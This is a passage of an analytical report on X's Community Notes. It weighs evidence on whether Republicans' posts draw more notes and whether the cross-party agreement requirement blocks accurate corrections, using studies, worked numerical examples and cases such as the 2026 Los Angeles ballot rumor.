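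The objection to bridging would still apply if both parties were equally biased. In the earlier example, the two camps were equally stubborn, and Party A's side still gained an advantage.

### What politicians supply

Republican members of Congress linked to untrustworthy sites more often than Democratic members, but the data don't show whether this changed what their followers shared. Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, scored public figures by how many of their statements PolitiFact's fact-checkers had rated false. Twitter users who followed less accurate public figures shared news from sites that both fact-checkers and politically balanced panels rated as lower quality, even after the researchers accounted for the users' ideology. Following these public figures may lead users to share worse news, or users who already like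 such news may choose to follow them.

The way politicians talk may also matter. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (Lasser, Aroyehun et al., 2023) distinguishes "fact speaking", which appeals to evidence, from "belief speaking", which treats sincerity as honesty regardless of evidence. Among Republicans in Congress, a 10% increase in belief speaking was associated with a 12.8-point drop in the NewsGuard scores of the sites they shared. The study found no such relationship among Democrats.

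The asymmetry is not necessarily a permanent feature of the right. *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* describes a mathematical model in which two sides compete for public opinion and the less popular side resorts to misinformation more. If the model is right, a shift in popularity could change which side shares more. People across the political spectrum also have an incentive to post low-quality material. PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* describes a study of seven platforms, some left-leaning and some right-leaning, on which a user's links to the lowest-quality sites drew about 7% more engagement than the same user's links to high-quality ones.

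### How far the premise holds

The evidence for a partisan gap is strongest for links shared on Twitter in the United States from 2016 to 2022. The gap appears among both voters and members of Congress, whether the ratings come from professionals or balanced panels. Facebook data from 2020 show a similar gap, but they mostly measure exposure rather than sharing. Evidence on the accuracy of individual claims is much narrower and comes largely from the pandemic. In Europe, the better-supported contrast is between the radical right and most other parties.

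The trend over time is less clear than the congressional figures suggest. While Republicans in Congress were linking to more untrustworthy sites, *Political polarization of news media and influencers on Twitter* found that fake news fell from 10% to 6% of tweets with news links between the 2016 and 2020 elections. There is little evidence from after 2022, partly because Twitter, now X, stopped giving researchers access to its data. A critic of Community Notes can reasonably assume that American conservatives shared more misinformation in the years before the program expanded, but would need newer evidence to say how large the difference is among the posts that contributors see now.

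## Whose posts attract notes, and whose notes win agreement?

On X, posts by Republicans attract more notes than posts by Democrats, and the notes on Republicans' posts also win agreement more often. Renault and colleagues found both patterns in 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that called posts misleading. The notes covered 162,228 posts by 39,140 users. Unlike the studies of shared links, this one could include posts without links, and its verdicts came from raters on X instead of professional fact-checkers.

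The result is good evidence that bridging does not push the two parties toward equal totals. It is weaker evidence that Republicans share more misinformation, because contributors choose which posts to flag, raters on both sides influence which notes appear, and some flagged posts may have disappeared before anyone could identify their authors.

### Sorting the posts by party

Renault and colleagues inferred each author's party, mostly from the accounts the author followed. One method checked whether the politicians and other public figures an author followed were mainly Democrats or Republicans. The other was a statistical model that placed authors on a scale from −2.5 (strongly liberal) to 2.5 (strongly conservative). The researchers counted authors above 1 as Republicans and everyone else as Democrats. When the two methods gave different results, or one gave none, the researchers used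 GPT-4o mini to classify the author's politics from their 500 most recent tweets. They kept authors in the sample only if two of the three methods gave the same result.

Republicans' posts received more displayed notes than Democrats' posts under all three methods, though the size of the gap varied. The ratio was 1.7 with the first method alone, 2.1 with the second alone, and 2.3 with the combined method.

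### A gap in proposals and a gap in agreement

The ratio of 2.3 combines two smaller gaps of about the same size.

| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.50 |
| Proposed notes that X displayed | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Share of all displayed notes | 69.79% | 30.21% | 2.31 |

Multiplying the first two ratios gives the third. X displayed 13,658 notes on Republicans' posts and 5,911 on Democrats' posts. Renault and colleagues report a confidence interval of about 2.0 to 2.7 for the overall ratio.

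If X had displayed the same share of notes on each party's posts, the ratio would have stayed at 1.50. For the totals to be equal, X would have had to display about 15.6% of the notes on Democrats' posts, but it displayed 6.78%. So agreement among raters widened the gap note writers had created. This is evidence against the claim that bridging forces parity between the parties, at least in the United States in this period.

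A ratio of 2.3 doesn't show that corrections were proportional to falsehoods. If Republicans had written five misleading posts for every one by a Democrat, a larger share of Republicans' misleading posts would still have gone uncorrected.

Differences in the posters' prominence or subject matter do not explain the gap in display rates. In the raw figures, the odds of display were about 60% higher for a note on a Republican's post than for one on a Democrat's. The odds were 63% higher after Renault and colleagues controlled for the post's topic and the poster's verified status, follower count and number of tweets.

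The overall gap also appears in every subject they looked at:

| Topic | Share of posts with proposed notes | Republicans' share of posts with displayed notes |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 7.8% | 81.9% |
| Politics | 35.1% | 73.3% |
| Science | 12.7% | 68.8% |
| Other topics | 39.1% | 66.9% |
| Economy | 5.3% | 63.7% |

The gap is largest for health, which fits the earlier research on COVID-19 tweets. But the overall gap would remain if health were excluded, so claims about the pandemic don't fully explain it.

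### Do Republicans simply post more?

Republicans could receive more notes simply because they post more. To check this, Renault and colleagues randomly sampled 474,394 English tweets containing the word "the", posted between January 2014 and November 2024. They inferred the posters' party using only the first method. The Republican share rose considerably after Elon Musk bought Twitter, but Democrats still wrote more of the posts. The ratio of notes per post would therefore be higher than 2.3. If Democrats wrote 55% of posts, for example, it would be about 2.8.

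Searching for "the" samples ordinary posts reasonably well, because the word appears in tweets about almost anything, but ordinary posts rarely attract notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 35.8% of all notes proposed worldwide by March 2025 were on posts by 1,000 accounts. Posts from Musk's account alone had more than 19,000 notes.

Contributors can only flag posts they see, and they are far more likely to see a post with ten million views than one with fifty. A better base rate would weight posts by their views and leave out those that make no factual claim. If the most widely viewed accounts leaned Republican more than ordinary users did, the sample would understate how many Republican posts contributors saw.

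The right base rate also depends on the question. Testing whether a typical Republican post is more likely to be misleading requires a count of all posts. The objection to requiring agreement depends on the total number of false posts from each side, even if one side posts more overall.

### Who chooses the posts

Contributors choose which posts to write notes on, and they tend to choose posts by the other camp, a pattern known as counter-partisan flagging. Allen, Martel and Rand described it in 2022 in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, a study of the pilot program, which then had only about 5,000 notes. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's summary of the study, contributors' politics strongly predicted their ratings, and contributors were more likely to challenge posts by people they disagreed with. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same tendency in much more recent data.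 Contributors whose ratings place them on the left tend to write notes on posts by right-leaning accounts, and contributors on the right do the opposite.

People who flag their opponents' posts may still be right. According to MIT Sloan, Allen and her co-authors asked professional fact-checkers to evaluate 57 of the tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading. In 86% of cases, at least one fact-checker agreed with the flag, which is a lenient test. Martel thinks partisanship is a good incentive for checking facts and that platforms should account for it in their designs.

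Counter-partisan flagging, however, makes the gap in proposals hard to interpret. Suppose both parties share the same number of misleading posts, and each of 100 contributors writes one accurate note about the other side. If 60 lean Democratic and 40 lean Republican, Republicans' posts will receive 60 notes and Democrats' posts 40. That matches the 1.50 ratio in the actual data, even though the parties in this example don't differ in what they share.

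A fairly small group of writers could produce such an imbalance. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that 1% of the contributors allowed to write notes, about 4,000 people, wrote 31.2% of the notes.

### What other users want checked

Since July 2024, X users with a verified phone number have been able to request a note on a post without being contributors. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, used these requests to compare the posts users wanted checked with the posts contributors chose. They collected 98,685 English posts that had at least five requests by May 2025. Contributors had written at least one note on 53.6% of them.

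The researchers scored 10,492 of the 22,915 authors from −1 (Democrat) to 1 (Republican), based on the public figures they followed. The average score was −0.035 for all requested posts, 0.023 for those that received a note and −0.095 for those that did not. If every author had been at one end of the scale, these averages would mean that Republicans wrote about 48% of the requested posts, 51% of those with notes and 45% of those without. Requesters asked for notes on slightly more posts by Democrats, but contributors were slightly more likely to write notes on the requested posts by Republicans.

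The noted posts in this pool were split almost evenly between the parties, unlike the 60–40 split that Renault and colleagues found. The samples differ in that the requests here date from after the earlier study ended and cover the 2024 presidential campaign, and a post had to attract five requests to be included. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Harris campaign's account had the second-most requested posts, after Musk's.

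Chuai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how misleading each post was, to check whether contributors were simply choosing the more misleading ones. After controlling for that rating and other features of the post and author, they found that posts by authors at the Republican end of the scale had about 11% higher odds of receiving a note than posts by those at the Democratic end. Among political posts, the odds were about 26% higher.

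These figures could reflect bias in what contributors choose to check, or Republicans' posts could have been more misleading in ways that GPT-4.1 missed. The model's ratings are imperfect, and agreed with the averaged judgments of student assistants on 80% of the 200 posts that the researchers compared. Chuai and colleagues accept both readings, that contributors select by party and that the parties share different amounts of misinformation.

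The researchers also controlled for a score measuring how much each post's author followed public figures whose statements PolitiFact had rated false. Authors with high scores were much more likely to receive notes. The score is probably correlated with party, so controlling for it may remove part of the difference between Republicans and Democrats.

Contributors also chose different subjects than requesters did. Politics made up 42.4% of the requested posts that received no note, but 32.4% of those that received one. Chuai and colleagues suggest that contributors may prefer posts that are easier to check.

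### Why notes on Republicans' posts win agreement more often

Renault and colleagues acknowledge that a surplus of Democratic contributors could inflate the number of notes on Republicans' posts, but argue that, under bridging, it would not explain those notes' higher display rate. If anything, contributors who flagged Republicans too readily should have had more of their notes fail. Similarly, customs officers who search one group's bags on weaker suspicion should find contraband in a smaller share of them.

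This argument is reasonable, but customs officers can see whether a bag contains contraband. On Community Notes, whether a note is displayed depends on ratings, some of which come from the post author's own camp. A higher display rate could therefore have several causes.

The most straightforward explanation is that the flagged Republican posts were more often misleading. A second possibility is that one camp writes better notes. People on the left tend to flag people on the right, so notes on Republicans' posts might do well because left-leaning contributors cite better sources or write more carefully.

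The available evidence doesn't favor this second explanation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no statistically significant difference between left-leaning and right-leaning contributors in the share of their notes that X displayed. Left-leaning contributors wrote 60.3% of the American notes that cited professional fact-checks, but X displayed only 17.6% of them, compared with 26.9% of those by right-leaning contributors. Perhaps left-leaning raters are more willing to accept a correction of their own side when it comes from a fact-checker they trust.

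A third possibility is that Republican-leaning raters are readier than Democratic-leaning raters to approve corrections of their own side. Even a modest difference could decide whether a borderline note appears. In the earlier simplified scoring example, a note appears if the two camps' approval averages at least 0.60. Suppose two equally accurate notes, one on a post from each party, each get 0.90 from the other side. If Republican-leaning raters give the note on their own side's post 0.35, it averages 0.625 and appears. If Democratic-leaning raters give the note on theirs 0.25, it averages 0.575 and stays hidden.

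In the 2022 survey by Wojcik and colleagues, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to find high-scoring notes helpful, which makes this explanation seem less plausible. But the respondents were ordinary users, and the figures did not separate corrections of Republicans from corrections of Democrats.

Finally, one camp might propose more notes that have little chance of being displayed. Contributors wrote 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts during the period that Renault and colleagues studied, and X displayed 13 of them. The researchers cite this to show that a polarized discussion can attract notes whether or not the posts are misleading.

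Weak notes like these would change how the overall gap divides between proposals and display rates. Suppose half of the notes on Democrats' posts had no chance of being displayed, and their authors had never written them. The gap in proposals would double to 3.0, and the display rate on those posts would double to about 13.6%, above the Republican rate of 10.4%. The agreement requirement would then seem to have narrowed the gap between the parties, although X would have displayed the same notes and the overall ratio would still be 2.3.

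One version of this explanation, that most notes on Democratic posts fail because contributors write several competing notes on the same post, is probably wrong. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti avoided the problem of duplicate notes by counting posts instead of notes. Of the American posts with at least one proposed note, 8.3% of those by left-leaning users and 12.9% of those by right-leaning users had a displayed note. The ratio is 1.55, almost the same as the ratio for notes.

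The best evidence that the posts themselves differ comes from the requested posts. Chuai and colleagues reran X's scoring software and compared the helpfulness scores of notes on different kinds of posts. Notes scored higher when GPT-4.1 had rated the post as more misleading, and when the post's author followed more of the public figures whom PolitiFact had found inaccurate. With both factors held constant, moving from the Democratic to the Republican end of the scale raised a note's score by only about 0.01, a difference not reliably distinguishable from zero.

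One would expect this if notes on Republicans' posts did better because the posts were more misleading. But the evidence is indirect, because GPT-4.1 makes mistakes and the measure of whom people follow is probably related to party.

A higher display rate for notes on Republicans' posts could alone reflect more misinformation from Republicans, more generous Republican raters, or both. To separate these explanations properly, researchers would need accuracy judgments on a large sample of flagged posts and proposed notes, made by people who didn't know the parties involved. They could then compare display rates for only the accurate notes on misleading posts.

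### Posts that disappeared

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also warn that deleted posts can distort the comparison. X's public data include the notes on a deleted post but not its author, so the researchers could work out an author's politics only if the post was still up when they collected it. They collected posts up to March 2025. By then, 33.4% of posts with a displayed note were gone, compared with 15.1% of other posts with proposed notes. If one party's members are quicker to delete posts after a note appears, that party will seem to have received fewer notes than it did.

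They use an invented example to show that deletion could account for the whole difference between 8.3% and 12.9%. Suppose that on each side, 1,000 posts attract proposed notes, 130 of them receive a displayed note, and people delete 15% of the other 870. If people on the left delete 48.5% of their posts with displayed notes, about 67 of those remain among 807 surviving posts, or 8.3%. If people on the right delete only 16% of theirs, about 109 remain among 849, or 12.9%.

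To estimate deletions on each side, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti inferred each author's side from the sign of the note's viewpoint factor, which is available even after the post is deleted and is usually negative for posts from the right. Among posts with displayed notes, users had deleted 45.2% of those from the presumed left and 35.9% of those from the presumed right. After correcting for deletions, they estimated display rates of 11.8% for the left and 15.6% for the right, though their deletion rates imply about 16.1% for the right. The correction reduces the right-to-left ratio from 1.55 to roughly 1.3 or 1.4.

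Renault and colleagues also needed to know who had written each post. If posts were missing from their data at the same rates, the full count of displayed notes would be about 21,300 on Republicans' posts, rather than 13,658, and about 10,800 on Democrats' posts, rather than 5,911. The overall ratio of Republicans' notes to Democrats' would fall from 2.3 to about 2.0. Deletion alone would explain the gap only if Democrats had deleted about 72% of their posts with displayed notes while Republicans deleted 35.9%.

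A second result is harder to reconcile with the claim that agreement widened the gap. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti included notes on deleted posts, notes with negative factors and notes with positive factors had statistically indistinguishable display rates.

However, the sign of the factor is least reliable for displayed notes. A note that both camps approve of has a factor close to zero, so a few ratings can flip its sign. Suppose there are 600 notes on Republicans' posts, 60 of them displayed, and 400 on Democrats' posts, 28 of them displayed. The true display rates are 10% and 7%. If the sign identifies the right party for 85% of the hidden notes but only 65% of the displayed ones, the rates will seem to be 8.7% and 9.0%, which hides the real gap. The same errors would make the parties' deletion rates look more alike than they are, so the correction for deletions would be too small.

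The comparison by note writer also found no difference in display rates, and it does not have this weakness because a contributor's position is based on all of their ratings. But contributors also write notes about their own side and about posts unrelated to politics, which would dilute any difference between the parties.

If notes on both parties' posts are displayed at equal rates, requiring agreement would not have changed the gap in proposed notes, and Republicans' posts would still have about one and a half times as many displayed notes as Democrats' posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recommend collecting posts as soon as they receive notes, before any note is displayed, so that later deletions cannot affect the result.

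## How many accurate corrections never appear, and why?

Most of the notes that X displays seem accurate. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, a result that Miller and colleagues cite in the program's favor. But the objection to requiring agreement is about the share of accurate notes that X never displays.

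Suppose contributors propose 1,000 accurate notes and 200 inaccurate ones, and X displays 97 of the accurate notes and 3 of the inaccurate ones. Then 97% of the displayed notes are accurate, but 903 accurate notes stay hidden. A higher threshold for display could raise that percentage, but it would also tend to hide more of the accurate notes.

No study appears to have measured the second figure for X as a whole. That would require checking the accuracy of a large random sample of proposed notes, including the hidden ones. Researchers have instead counted how many notes X displays, whether accurate or not, and checked accuracy only in small samples of heavily rated notes.

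### How often X displays a note

The fullest count comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (*Science Advances*, 2026), who analyzed 1.9 million notes written by March 2025. X had displayed 11.97% of the notes that called a post misleading. Raters had agreed that only another 2.81% were Not Helpful, and the remaining 85.22% were undecided.

How often X displays a note depends heavily on the subject. Among American notes, it displayed 39.0% of those that mentioned scams, fraud or impersonation, 11.7% of those about Russia and Ukraine, 6.0% of those that named the main parties or their recent presidential candidates, and 5.5% of those about Israel and the Palestinians. *Two Fault Lines* reports the same ranking, with raters agreeing easily on notes about fraud but having trouble agreeing on notes about elections and Gaza.

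Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared election notes with all notes from the same periods, which ran from a month before each of four elections to a week after.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% | 0.47 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% | 0.75 |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% | 0.76 |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% | 0.72 |

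The second column of percentages includes the election notes, so the gap between election notes and other notes is wider than it looks. If half of the American notes in those weeks were about the election, X would have displayed 22.5% of the others. But the researchers identified election notes with broad keywords. The American list includes "president" and "debate", and the British one includes "economy" and "tax", so the comparison is effectively between political notes and notes in general.

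A shortage of ratings probably doesn't explain the gap. Political posts made up 65.2% of the posts with proposed notes but drew 76.6% of the ratings, or about 1.75 times as many ratings per post as other subjects. Poor notes might explain some of the gap. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not test whether the hidden notes were accurate, and people may write more opinionated notes about elections than about cryptocurrency scams.

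They also suggest why notes on other subjects are displayed more easily. The viewpoint scale mostly reflects politics, so two raters at opposite ends may still have the same view of a soccer rumor. The formula then counts their approval as agreement between opponents, although they never disagreed about soccer. The display rate for scam notes is therefore a poor guide to how many election notes would appear if nobody defended their own side.

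Accounts on both sides of politics have low rates. Of the posts that had attracted proposed notes and were still online, X displayed a note on 2.6% of Elon Musk's and 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign. The rate was 33.1% for one well-known account that posts conspiracy theories. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X chooses how much polarizing content to leave unresolved by setting the threshold and the penalties in the formula.

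### Why a note may be missing

A false post can lack a displayed note because nobody wrote one, too few people rated the note, or the raters split. The agreement requirement could have blocked a correction only if the raters split.

Often, no one writes a note at all. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that contributors had proposed a note on just 12.5% of the posts where users had requested one. Most of these posts had a single request, and many may not have needed a note. But Poynter (2024) describes hundreds of checkable claims in X's Election Integrity Community, including some with millions of views, that received no notes.

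Other notes receive few ratings. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, for example, DiResta describes a viral false story that the Texas politician James Talarico had been hospitalized in a mental institution. Contributors proposed more than a hundred notes on the story, and about 2% had been successful when she checked. Her program's note received five ratings, too few for it to appear even if all five had been favorable.

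That leaves 46% of undecided notes with ten ratings or more. Even ten ratings don't usually settle a note's status. Miller and colleagues report that among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a final verdict, 10.4% were rated Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, so about four in five were still undecided. Some of these notes were probably mediocre, and others may have had ratings from only one camp. The 46% is therefore an upper limit on the share of undecided notes that failed because raters were split, and the share that were also accurate must be smaller.

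These causes also affect one another. Raters are free to ignore a note they dislike, and under the basic formula a note can do worse when a camp ignores it than when the camp opposes it. Writers who expect a note to fail may not bother to write it. Similarly, X's own AI program, which proposed 41% of all notes in June 2026, first predicts for most posts whether any note is likely to be displayed, and it skips the least promising posts. It also deletes its notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

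Miller and colleagues designed the program this way to save raters' time. But on a subject where raters usually split, the design could lead to fewer notes rather than more deadlocked ones, and a blocked correction would then look like a lack of coverage. The 54% figure excludes deleted notes.

Simulations suggest that incomplete ratings can keep many helpful notes hidden. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports a "suppression rate", apparently the share of helpful notes that the algorithm leaves hidden. With 2,000 simulated raters who each rated all 2,000 notes, the rate was 1.3%. In larger simulations, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters whose leniency, polarization and choice of notes varied, it stayed above 40%. These results depend on the assumptions used to simulate the raters, but they suggest that X could hide many good notes even if few people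 voted out of party loyalty.

Real raters show signs of loyalty. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* compares "similar" and "dissimilar" raters, roughly those from the same camp and those from the opposing one. Similar raters favored notes almost equally whether they cited high-quality or low-quality sites. Dissimilar raters tended to mark notes down, especially those that cited high-quality sites. If raters objected mainly to weak sources, one would expect them to be harsher on notes that cited low-quality sites.

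Some accurate notes may also fail to appear partly because of how they are written. *Two Fault Lines* matched nearly two million notes to their authors and found that 71.2% fell in the author's own camp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A note can lean one way simply because it corrects the other side, or because its author added a jab. Raters who reject a note with a jab may still accept its facts.

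Even a note that wins agreement may not last. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes an influencer who asked his followers 24 times in 2024 to rate notes on his posts unhelpful. Half of those posts no longer had a visible note. The researchers do not claim that his appeals caused every removal, but anyone who checked the posts later would have struggled to tell these notes from ones that had never appeared.

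### False posts about the 2026 midterms

On October 19, 2026, NewsGuard reviewed 189 posts on X that repeated false claims about the midterm elections. A day later, according to IBTimes UK, only 13 of them (6.9%) carried a note. One post without a note, about voting hours in Texas, had been up for more than seven months and had over 270,000 views.

This is strong evidence that X left most of these posts uncorrected, but it is not by itself evidence of a veto. The reported figures omit how many of the other 176 posts had a proposed note and how many ratings those notes had.

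The ISD report gives some idea of how the 176 might divide. De la Fuente and colleagues collected two samples of 50 widely shared posts with false claims, one about Hurricanes Helene and Milton and the other about the identity of the man who tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. They looked for both hidden and displayed notes. The counts below are approximate because the report gives percentages.

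| Posts about | Total | Note displayed | Note proposed but not displayed | No note proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hurricanes | 50 | 5 | 22 | 23 |
| The gunman | 50 | 11 | 6 | 33 |
| The 2026 midterms | 189 | 13 | Not reported | Not reported |

About half of the uncorrected posts in the hurricane sample had a proposed note, compared with about 15% in the other sample. If the share among the midterm posts was within this range, between 26 and 88 of the 176 had a proposed note.

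The true number could well be higher. Both ISD samples date from before X let AI programs write notes, and Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after that change. Elections also last longer than a hurricane or a shooting, so contributors had more time to respond. But a waiting note isn't necessarily accurate, and it may have failed for lack of ratings.

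### The Los Angeles ballot count

The clearest example of blocking is the Los Angeles rumor that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes. DiResta traced it to a sixty-second delay between two updates from the Associated Press's automated feed on the night of June 3, 2026. The first update added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included incumbent Karen Bass and Nithya Raman. The second added votes for the group that included Pratt.

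Someone took a screenshot between the two steps, and other users shared it as proof of fraud. Pratt had gained 21,870 votes over both steps, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521). Anyone could check this on the county's results page. The federal prosecutor for Los Angeles, who worked for Trump's Justice Department, reviewed the county's records and said the claim was false.

DiResta downloaded X's public data on June 10 and found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim. X displayed none of the notes. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, with links to sources such as the county's results. Most of the writers were people, though AI programs wrote 13 of the notes by themselves.

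Two of the three causes seem not to apply here, because contributors had written plenty of notes and, DiResta reports, the notes received plenty of ratings. NoteTracker, a dashboard run by Toronto Metropolitan University, separates notes that lack ratings from notes on which raters are deadlocked, and it classified nearly all of these notes as deadlocked. DiResta concludes that partisan disagreement can amount to a veto on a basic fact-check.

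She does not give the number of ratings or show how each camp voted, so the party-line split is her interpretation. It is plausible, since the evidence was unusually clear and the people most likely to resist it were those who wanted to believe the count was rigged. The notes were also only about a week old when she downloaded the data, and raters have two weeks before X locks a note's status, so some notes could still have appeared later. But a correction that arrived after that first week would have missed most of the audience.

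The notes all addressed one rumor, and many of the same people probably rated several of them, so the case is closer to one example than to 51 separate failures that could be used to estimate a rate.

The agreement requirement also stopped some bad notes. In eight of the 60, the writer argued that the false claim was true, and one of these notes gave the odds of Pratt's shutout as one in trillions. If the people who saw and rated the posts were mostly inclined to believe them, one of these notes might have appeared under a simple majority vote.

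### Samples in which someone checked the notes

A few researchers have checked whether heavily rated notes were accurate and then whether those notes appeared. This is the most direct way to find blocked corrections, but the samples are small.

De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes that received the most votes between March 2024 and March 2025. They judged 11 of them to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two, so at least nine good notes stayed hidden. The uncorrected posts included false claims that the 2020 election was stolen and misleadingly edited footage of Trump, so leaving notes unpublished did not always help the same side.

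The ratio of nine in eleven shouldn't be applied to notes in general, because the notes with the most votes are likely to be contested ones and the ISD's own analysts decided which were accurate. The other 14 notes, more than half of the most heavily rated, fell short of the ISD's standard. This suggests that X may be right to keep a large share of its undecided notes hidden.

de la Fuente and colleagues also submitted a summary of the research to Meta's Oversight Board as a public comment. It says that accurate and well-sourced notes about politically charged events "frequently went unpublished". The comment draws on the same study, so it adds no independent evidence.

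The broader part of the ISD study is limited evidence about blocking because its sample contained only displayed notes, so it cannot show how many political notes contributors had proposed. About half of the roughly 27,000 notes were on "soft news" such as entertainment and lifestyle stories. Notes on political posts appeared faster than the others, at a median of 13.2 hours after the post, compared with 16.8. The researchers infer that the difficulty with political notes is getting them displayed at all, not getting them displayed quickly.

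A larger sample comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had sued unsuccessfully. For its report *How X's Community Notes System Falls Short on Misleading Election Claims* (2024), CCDH searched for notes about elections written between January and August 2024. It kept posts that contradicted an independent fact-check and whose notes had at least 150 ratings in total, which left 283 misleading posts. CCDH counted a note as accurate if it explained what was wrong with the post, agreed with a fact-check and linked to one.

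On 209 of the 283 posts (74%), contributors had proposed an accurate note but X had displayed no note. CCDH describes the 74% as a share of accurate notes, but it is a share of posts. X displayed a note on another 20 posts, and the remaining 54 had neither a displayed note nor an accurate one. If all 20 displayed notes were accurate, X left the correction hidden on 209 of the 229 posts that had an accurate note, or 91%.

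A lack of ratings may explain some of these cases, though it explains less here than for notes in general. The minimum of 150 ratings applied to all the notes on a post combined, so a post with twenty notes could have qualified with an average of fewer than eight ratings per note. The sample also left out quieter posts, which may have caused less conflict. X's critics chose the posts and judged the notes, though their use of outside fact-checks limited their discretion.

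ABC News' *Report says crowd-sourced fact checks on X fail to address flood* (2024) quotes X as responding that thousands of notes on elections and politics had met its high standard that year. Keith Coleman, who oversees the program, said that the notes were effective because of their quality. Both sides could be right, since X could display thousands of notes and still have a failure rate of 91% on the most contested posts. X did not say how many accurate notes had failed.

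### The missing figure

No study appears to have measured how often accurate notes are blocked on each party's posts. Critics of the agreement requirement need this figure to show that one party's supporters use the requirement to protect more of their own falsehoods. Renault and colleagues sorted notes by the author's party but did not check whether each note was accurate. The ISD and CCDH checked accuracy but did not calculate rates for each party.

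CCDH came closest, because it sorted the 209 uncorrected posts by claim. In 79 posts the claim was that the 2020 election was stolen, in 73 that Democrats were importing illegal voters, and in 24 that voting systems were unreliable. These three claims, which were mostly popular on the right, account for 84% of the posts. Another 16 posts made misleading claims about Trump, such as that he was no longer eligible to run.

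But CCDH did not sort the 20 posts with displayed notes the same way. If 17 of them were also about claims popular on the right, X would have failed to display about 91% of the accurate notes on those claims and about 92% of those on everything else. The right would then have had more uncorrected posts because it had more misleading posts in the sample, not because its supporters blocked a larger share of corrections.

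Display rates by party don't show how many accurate notes never appear either. Suppose contributors write 1,000 notes on each party's posts, and X displays 104 of those on Republicans' posts and 68 of those on Democrats', the rates Renault and colleagues found. Suppose also that all the displayed notes are accurate. The table shows two possibilities.

| Accurate notes on Republicans' posts | Accurate notes on Democrats' posts | Share hidden, Republicans' posts | Share hidden, Democrats' posts |
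|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 58% | 73% |
| 400 | 150 | 74% | 55% |

Accurate corrections of Democrats fail more often in the first row, and accurate corrections of Republicans fail more often in the second, even though X displays the same number of notes in both. Some hidden notes would also lack ratings, and researchers would have to exclude them before counting the rest as blocked.

Outsiders could do this work on X because it publishes its notes and ratings, which Meta and TikTok do not. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, a Meta executive said in September 2025 that contributors had written more than 15,000 notes and that the company had published 6% of them. Nobody outside Meta can check how many of the rest were accurate or whose posts they would have corrected.

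## Does requiring agreement reward false balance?

Critics of bridging use "false balance" for at least four different things:

- Silence: one side's false claims go uncorrected more often.
- Equal sanctions: a platform corrects or punishes both parties about equally often, although one of them breaks the rules more.
- A settled question shown as open: readers see two positions side by side and conclude that the experts are divided.
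- Diluted wording: writers weaken an accurate correction until both sides will accept it.

Requiring cross-party agreement does not impose equal sanctions on both parties. The objection that it leaves some false claims without a note is the same as the complaint that it blocks corrections. The charge of false balance is more serious when it concerns wording, because the scoring rule can reward a vaguer note over a more informative one, and a vague note can make a settled question look open. It is unclear, however, how often writers dilute their notes to win agreement.

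### Silence

A missing note isn't false balance in the strict sense, because it doesn't present two positions as equals. When X displayed no notes on the Los Angeles ballot rumor, readers of those posts saw only the false position, which is arguably worse.

Leaving a false post without a note could still mislead people about the parties. Readers who know that X corrects some posts may assume that an uncorrected post is accurate. If accurate notes fail more often on one party's posts, that party will look more truthful to them than it is. Testing this requires the missing figure from the previous section, the share of accurate notes that the camps block on each party's posts.

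### Equal sanctions and the Facebook episode

The best-known example of a platform worrying about unequal sanctions is Facebook, though the case did not involve bridging. After the 2016 election, an internal effort called Project P (for "propaganda") identified dozens of pages that had spread false news. Nearly all of the pages came from overseas, had financial motives and leaned right, according to *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020), a Washington Post investigation republished by the Anchorage Daily News.

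People familiar with a meeting that December said Joel Kaplan, Facebook's most senior Republican, objected to removing all the pages. "We can't remove all of it because it will disproportionately affect conservatives," he reportedly said. The company quickly removed a few of the worst pages and left most of the others up.

Kaplan also reportedly said that conservatives did not believe the pages were fake news, and asked for time to write guidelines that the company could defend to its critics. So he may have wanted a more defensible rule rather than equal totals. The account relies on anonymous sources, and Facebook denied that political calculations guided its decisions.

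Business Insider, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Mark Zuckerberg approved a 2017 change to Facebook's news feed that reduced traffic to progressive sites, because the change would otherwise have mostly affected conservative media. A Facebook spokesperson told Salon (2020) that the company had not intended to affect individual publishers. Windows Central's *Facebook relaxed misinformation rules for conservative outlets to stop bias accusations* summarizes an NBC News report that Facebook removed misinformation "strikes" from conservative pages. BuzzFeed News describes an internal memo that also accused Kaplan's team of removing such penalties.

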